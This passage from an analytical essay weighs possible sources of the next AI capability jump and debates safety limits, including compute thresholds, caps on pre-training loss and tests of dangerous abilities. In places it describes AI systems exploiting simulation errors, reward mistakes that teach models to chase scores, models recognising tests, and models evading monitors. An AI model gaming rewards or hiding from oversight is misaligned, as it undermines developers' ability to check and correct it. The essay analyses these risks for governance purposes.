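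The approach has worked well in games and in some simple robotics. DeepMind's MuZero mastered chess, Go and Atari with a learned model as early as 2019. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then move unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, with success rates of 65% to 80% for picking them up and placing them. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned a simulation of the game Minecraft from recorded play, then learned to find diamonds by practising only inside the simulation. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

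DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generated a world from a written description and let a user walk around in it. It could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes. Such systems might eventually give other AI systems endless practice, which would help with the shortage of good reinforcement-learning tasks. But an agent that trains in a generated world can learn to exploit the simulation's errors, for instance by walking through a gap where a wall should be.

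Language models have gained some of the same abilities without a separate simulator. In 2023 a system called Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft and made diamond tools. Its task was much easier than Dreamer 4's, because it received the state of the game as text and could use high-level commands. By the end of 2025, language models were also completing nearly three-quarters of the tasks in OSWorld, where they have to anticipate what a click will do.

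There is evidence that next-token prediction can produce an internal model of the world, though sometimes a poor one. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It predicted turns almost perfectly, but the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible roads, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it was forced to take detours.

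Pachocki presents the strongest alternative to LeCun's view. He argues that most AI techniques merely draw on what pre-training has already produced. If so, a separate world model may be unnecessary. So far this argument is more convincing for software and mathematics than for fast physical movement, where words leave out much of what matters. A fair test would compare two robot controllers with the same data and computing power, only one of which plans using a learned simulation. If that one did far better at unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar buildings, world models would be a strong candidate for the next step-change. That result would be much stronger evidence than better-looking simulated worlds.

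### AI systems that do AI research

The candidates so far are methods for improving a model. An AI system that does AI research could help find such methods, and each better model could be a better researcher. If step-changes continue at the rate that produced GPT-3, ChatGPT and reasoning models, the chance of another within two years is about 60%. If automated research doubled that rate, the chance would rise to more than 80%.

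The longer-term effect depends on whether research gets easier or harder. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop. If each generation cut the time needed for the next by 30%, ten generations would take 39 months. If each generation instead took 10% longer because new ideas became harder to find, despite the AI's help, ten would take 191 months. People call the first process recursive self-improvement, but AI can do a great deal of research without starting such a process.

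### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of AI use.

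OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. Huxiu reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of the time at inference code, the software that runs finished models.

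These success rates imply a limited speed-up. If all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, and the agents' successes took no human time, removing 46% of the work would make the researcher 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.85, times as fast. The same calculation for March gives 1.3. The actual speed-up could be higher, because agents can also help with tasks they don't finish, or lower, because people have to find and correct the agents' failures.

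### The acceleration at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, METR based its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace on internal data and about fifteen interviews, and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

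The estimate applies to well-defined tasks. METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

Even doubling the rate of capability growth would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on the product of training compute and the efficiency of the company's methods, so their growth rates add up. Suppose better methods normally contribute 2 units of growth a year and extra compute contributes 1. If compute grew no faster, doubling the total from 3 to 6 would require methods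 to contribute 5 units, or 2.5 times as much as before. If methods and compute had contributed equally, methods would have to contribute 3 times as much.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows only at its old rate, a company needs 4 times the labour to double the rate of discovery and 9 times to triple it. Cotra settles on roughly ten times the labour, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find as a company uses up the easier ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a similar gain, about twelvefold, from internal models. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a tenfold gain would mean researchers could do the same work in a tenth of the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's success rate of 46%,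 unless Anthropic's internal systems are far better or partial help saves a lot of time.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Few outsiders had expected this so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

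### The warning for 2027

Pachocki expects the effects to reach pre-training next. According to overfeed.news, he considers it conceivable that an "avalanche" of basic advances in pre-training will begin as early as 2027. He compares this to mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year with few results, until solutions suddenly began to appear one after another at a loss of about 0.76.

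Pre-training already shows small signs of this. Huxiu reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change. These are anecdotes from a company that sells Codex, but they involve original ideas, not just faster coding. Pachocki calls the avalanche only conceivable, so 2027 is an early possibility rather than his central forecast.

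Patel gives a reason to think AI research may suit AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand a subject, and many of the open problems that AI solves are valuable mainly for the theories they might inspire. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can measure that. He also cites Sholto Douglas's argument that researchers had the main ingredients of the transformer two years before anyone combined them. If other good combinations remain unnoticed, an AI that has read every paper and can work continuously should be well placed to find them.

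After Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that models were already intelligent enough to automate all AI research and lacked only know-how, supporting systems and experiments. He may be right, but those are major gaps. A proof checker can confirm a proof as soon as it is written, whereas a new pre-training method may do very well in a small run and fail in a large one. Large runs are expensive, so AI could produce thousands of good ideas that a company could not afford to test.

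### The case for a slower path

This objection is central to the scepticism of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. In 2025 he argued that past improvements in algorithms depended heavily on growing computing power, so a sudden increase in research labour alone might achieve much less than people expect. He also thinks research involves many skills besides abstract reasoning, and that AI will have to master a large part of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers. He expects AI's economic effects to come mainly from automating ordinary work broadly.

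The disagreement with Cotra is partly about how easily labour can replace experiments. Under Cotra's square-root formula, ten times the labour speeds up discovery 3.2 times. If the two inputs are harder to exchange, the rate might instead follow their harmonic mean:

2 / (1/10 + 1/1) = 1.8

Under this formula, even unlimited labour could not more than double the speed of discovery. METR's finding counts against this pessimistic version, since doubling overall progress would require methods to improve more than twice as fast. The formula could still hold if Anthropic had also greatly increased the computing power available for experiments, or if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3.

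John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a more familiar kind of bottleneck to Patel. A new model amazes people for about a month, and then they notice its poor judgement and failure to check its own work. It may write vastly more code than a person could without making its user 100 times as productive. Schulman thinks this cycle could repeat more often than people expect, though each new model removes some of the weaknesses.

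Charlie O'Neill suggests that the current combination of transformers and reinforcement learning may be far from the best possible learning system. Millions of automated researchers might then refine it quickly and still get stuck, because they would share its limitations. Toby Ord similarly sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields in mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. For AI research, his reply is strong if the next advance cleverly combines known methods, but weaker if it requires questioning the whole approach.

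The most convincing sign of a lasting change would be several successive models above the old trend, at more than one company, while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. A company could also give two similar research teams the same computing budget and restrict one to AI tools from a year earlier. This would separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed in 2026, although no company is likely to slow down half its researchers for long.

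### How the candidates compare

Larger pre-training runs and automated research have the strongest recent evidence, though their contributions may be hard to separate if AI helps design the next base model. The evidence for new architectures and world models comes mostly from small or specialised systems, so a step-change from either would be more surprising.

| Candidate | Mechanism | Best evidence | Main obstacle | Confirming sign |
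|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, more data-efficient pre-training | More computing power, repeated text and checked synthetic data lower the loss | OpenAI's loss fell rapidly in 2026 | Fresh text may run short around 2030 | A new base model far exceeds the trend with unchanged post-training |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Rewards for whole projects teach planning and persistence | GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 | Very little information per token | Large gains on unrelated projects that no program can check |
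| New architectures and learning algorithms | Networks compute in more steps or learn more efficiently | Small looped networks and an automatically discovered learning rule | Small-scale gains often fail to last, and chips suit transformers | A compute advantage that widens with scale |
| World models | The system simulates the results of actions before choosing one | Robot arms handled new objects, and an agent found diamonds after practising only in simulation | Simulation errors, and competition from language models | Far better results on unfamiliar physical tasks with equal data and compute |
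| Automated AI research | AI finds and tests better methods, including those above | METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled | Experiments, judgement and ideas that get harder to find | Several models above trend at more than one company, without faster growth in staff or compute |

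## Safety planning for a jump nobody can name in advance

Most of the laws and safety policies that would apply to the next step-change already exist, and they rely on criteria chosen in advance. Some use a quantity, such as the computing power used for training, and others use a list of dangerous abilities. But the next step-change could come from a better learning method that makes models far more capable without more computing power, and the new abilities might not be on any list.

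### Computing-power thresholds

Several governments have used the number of training operations to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

Legislators had good reasons for this choice. A developer can calculate the number of operations before a run begins, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. Regulators can also track large runs, and only a few companies can afford them, so the rules don't affect other developers. While developers were improving models mainly by scaling up pre-training, more operations usually meant a more capable model.

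Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this last assumption was failing as companies turned from larger pre-training runs to reasoning models. A threshold can count reinforcement learning, but it leaves out the computing power a model uses each time it answers. If a company lets a model write a hundred times as many tokens per problem, the model may solve much harder problems without any increase in its training total.

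Pre-training has since recovered, but partly through better methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture either. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

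Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, but this would help only temporarily. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year, a threshold ten times lower would stay useful for about two more years. If they cut it sixfold each year, the extra time would be about 15 months. A single large advance in training methods could use up the whole tenfold margin at once.

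Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as large training runs. Regulators can therefore reasonably use a company's total computing power to decide whether to watch it, but the size of a single training run is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

### Pachocki's common limits

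In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported. He followed this in November with a proposal for "common limits", which would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers agree on a first limit, based on pre-training loss and other measurements.
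2. They also agree on a specific advance in understanding or monitoring AI behaviour that they must make before anyone passes it.
3. Once they have made that advance, they set the next limit and the next requirement.

Pachocki's example of such an advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects current methods of checking models to get less reliable as loss falls, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

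He also admits that developers may not be testing today for the abilities he expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. This uncertainty is the best argument for the proposal, because a limit on loss doesn't require a list of dangers. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmark scores do.

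Comparing companies' models is awkward but probably manageable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any shared perplexity limit. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to adjust for. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

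### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan doesn't want loss to be the main basis for a limit, partly because loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. His clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

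If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A safety limit needs an upper bound. Ivanov's results for open models suggest that even a strict cap on loss might only halve the pace of progress.

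Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, or by training partly on a goal other than next-token prediction. Either change could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a worse score on a general capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers such lies easier for auditors to detect.

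Auditors could read the training code and data, and could train a suspicious model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the most blatant tricks, but doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as a trick, since a company might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or to change its tokenizer.

Kaplan's most debatable objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards riskier training, such as applying much more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a reward mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

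To support this argument, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model scored 3.19, the next two 3.10 and 2.79, and the largest 2.67. This is weak evidence that stronger base models are safer. It covers only four models from one company, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

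Better base models also bring their own risk, because a monitor can't read reasoning they don't write down. Kaplan replies that stronger base models will make better monitors too. He may be right, but nobody has shown that monitors will improve as fast as the models they check. Both kinds of training carry risks, so a limit on only one is hard to defend.

### Could a limit cause the next jump?

Larsen and colleagues raise a different problem, which they call an overhang. Under a cap on loss, researchers would keep finding better methods but couldn't use them in a large pre-training run. If the companies later raised the cap, they could apply all the unused methods at once, and so could any single company that broke it.

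Suppose a cap lasted a year and researchers improved their methods fast enough to lower the loss by 0.156, the annual rate estimated for OpenAI in 2026. The first model after the cap could then improve by as much as the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is close to a worst case, because researchers would learn less without large runs to test their ideas. Still, a rule meant to prevent a sudden jump could produce one, and someone could steal the unused methods while the cap was in force.

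Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, but the delay can be worthwhile if researchers use it to make models safer. They would like the companies to restrict the search for better pre-training methods as well. They think post-training alone might turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a cap on loss would come too late.

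### Several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- a general capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI
- tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. They would also test models that the public can't use, because a jump will probably happen inside a company first. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Outsiders who waited for a public release would have missed the period when Anthropic was already using the stronger model.

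Several measures are harder for a company to game than one, and a jump that doesn't show up in one may show up in another. But the measures will sometimes conflict. If loss has fallen below the limit but the capability score is not far above trend, companies under commercial pressure will want to follow the more convenient number. So they would need to decide beforehand whether one breach is enough to stop development, which is the kind of firm rule Pachocki's proposal calls for.

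### What tests of dangerous abilities can catch

Developers already test models for specific dangers before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes one of the more realistic methods, a simulated attack. To assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, testers might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and then compare the two groups' success rates.

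Such a test works regardless of how the model acquired its abilities. If a new architecture made a model much better at biology, the group using it should do better, even if the testers knew nothing about the architecture. But developers choose which dangers to test for in advance, so an unexpected ability could go unnoticed.

A test can also give very little warning of an ability that is on the list. In November 2026 Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher risk threshold for biology, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step-change in advance. That doubt is reasonable. Suppose a score of 60% on some test is dangerous, and a company prepares extra safeguards once a model reaches 45%. If each new model gains 5 points, the company gets its warning three models before the dangerous one. If a model scoring 40% is followed by one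 scoring 65%, the company gets no warning until it has a dangerous model. Starting preparations at 35% would have given some notice of this jump, but would also cause many more false alarms.

Forecasting the scores doesn't solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted how well AI agents would do on programming, cybersecurity and research benchmarks. It first used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, then used the rating to predict the benchmark score. A step-change would make the first prediction unreliable, because models would no longer improve at the old rate.

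Tests are also becoming less able to show that a model is safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing upper limits on what a model can do, which requires tests that models still fail. Even a model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could have a true success rate of about 3%, which is a lot if thousands of people can try. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and those abilities are one of the most likely sources of a jump.

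A limited release can reveal problems that tests miss. When OpenAI closely monitored limited use of a model that could work on long tasks, it saw behaviour that its earlier tests had not shown. For instance, its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to do better on them, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. This approach can find problems nobody thought of, but only after the model has started causing them, so it suits mistakes that people can reverse. Models that keep learning after release would need such checks continuously.

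### Measures that work without knowing the source

A general capability score is the simplest of these measures. The ECI registered the arrival of reasoning models, although nobody had designed it to do so, and Anthropic's version registered Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that much of the alarm about that model concerned its cybersecurity abilities. A company can therefore use a general score to spot a new model that needs closer study before anyone knows what is dangerous about it. The score won't reflect a narrow ability that its benchmarks don't test.

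Tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems would give earlier notice of a jump, because automated research could lead to any of the other candidates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish this figure, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would give little warning of a breakthrough by a few human researchers.

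Governments or companies could also limit the total computing power that goes into making models more capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers this to limits on individual models. A total limit would slow larger pre-training, longer reinforcement learning and the search for new architectures, without anyone having to guess which will matter most. Deciding what to count is difficult. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work and ignoring activities that need very little computing power. Finding a good new idea might take little computing power, but developers would still need plenty to test it and use it in a leading model.

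OpenAI's policy chief supports rules based on what models can do. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national requirements that include independent assessment, monitoring and reports of serious incidents. Incident reports don't depend on a forecast, and when one company reports a problem it didn't expect, every other company could test for it.

All of these checks take time, so the most useful general precaution may be a delay between training a model and relying on it. Dario Amodei has suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capability research. A few days would be enough to run benchmarks and basic tests of whether the model evades monitoring. A thorough outside review would take longer, since METR gave its verdict on Anthropic's July models almost four months later. A company that waited that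 long would lose more than the lead it gains from one new model, and few would accept such a delay unless their competitors did too.
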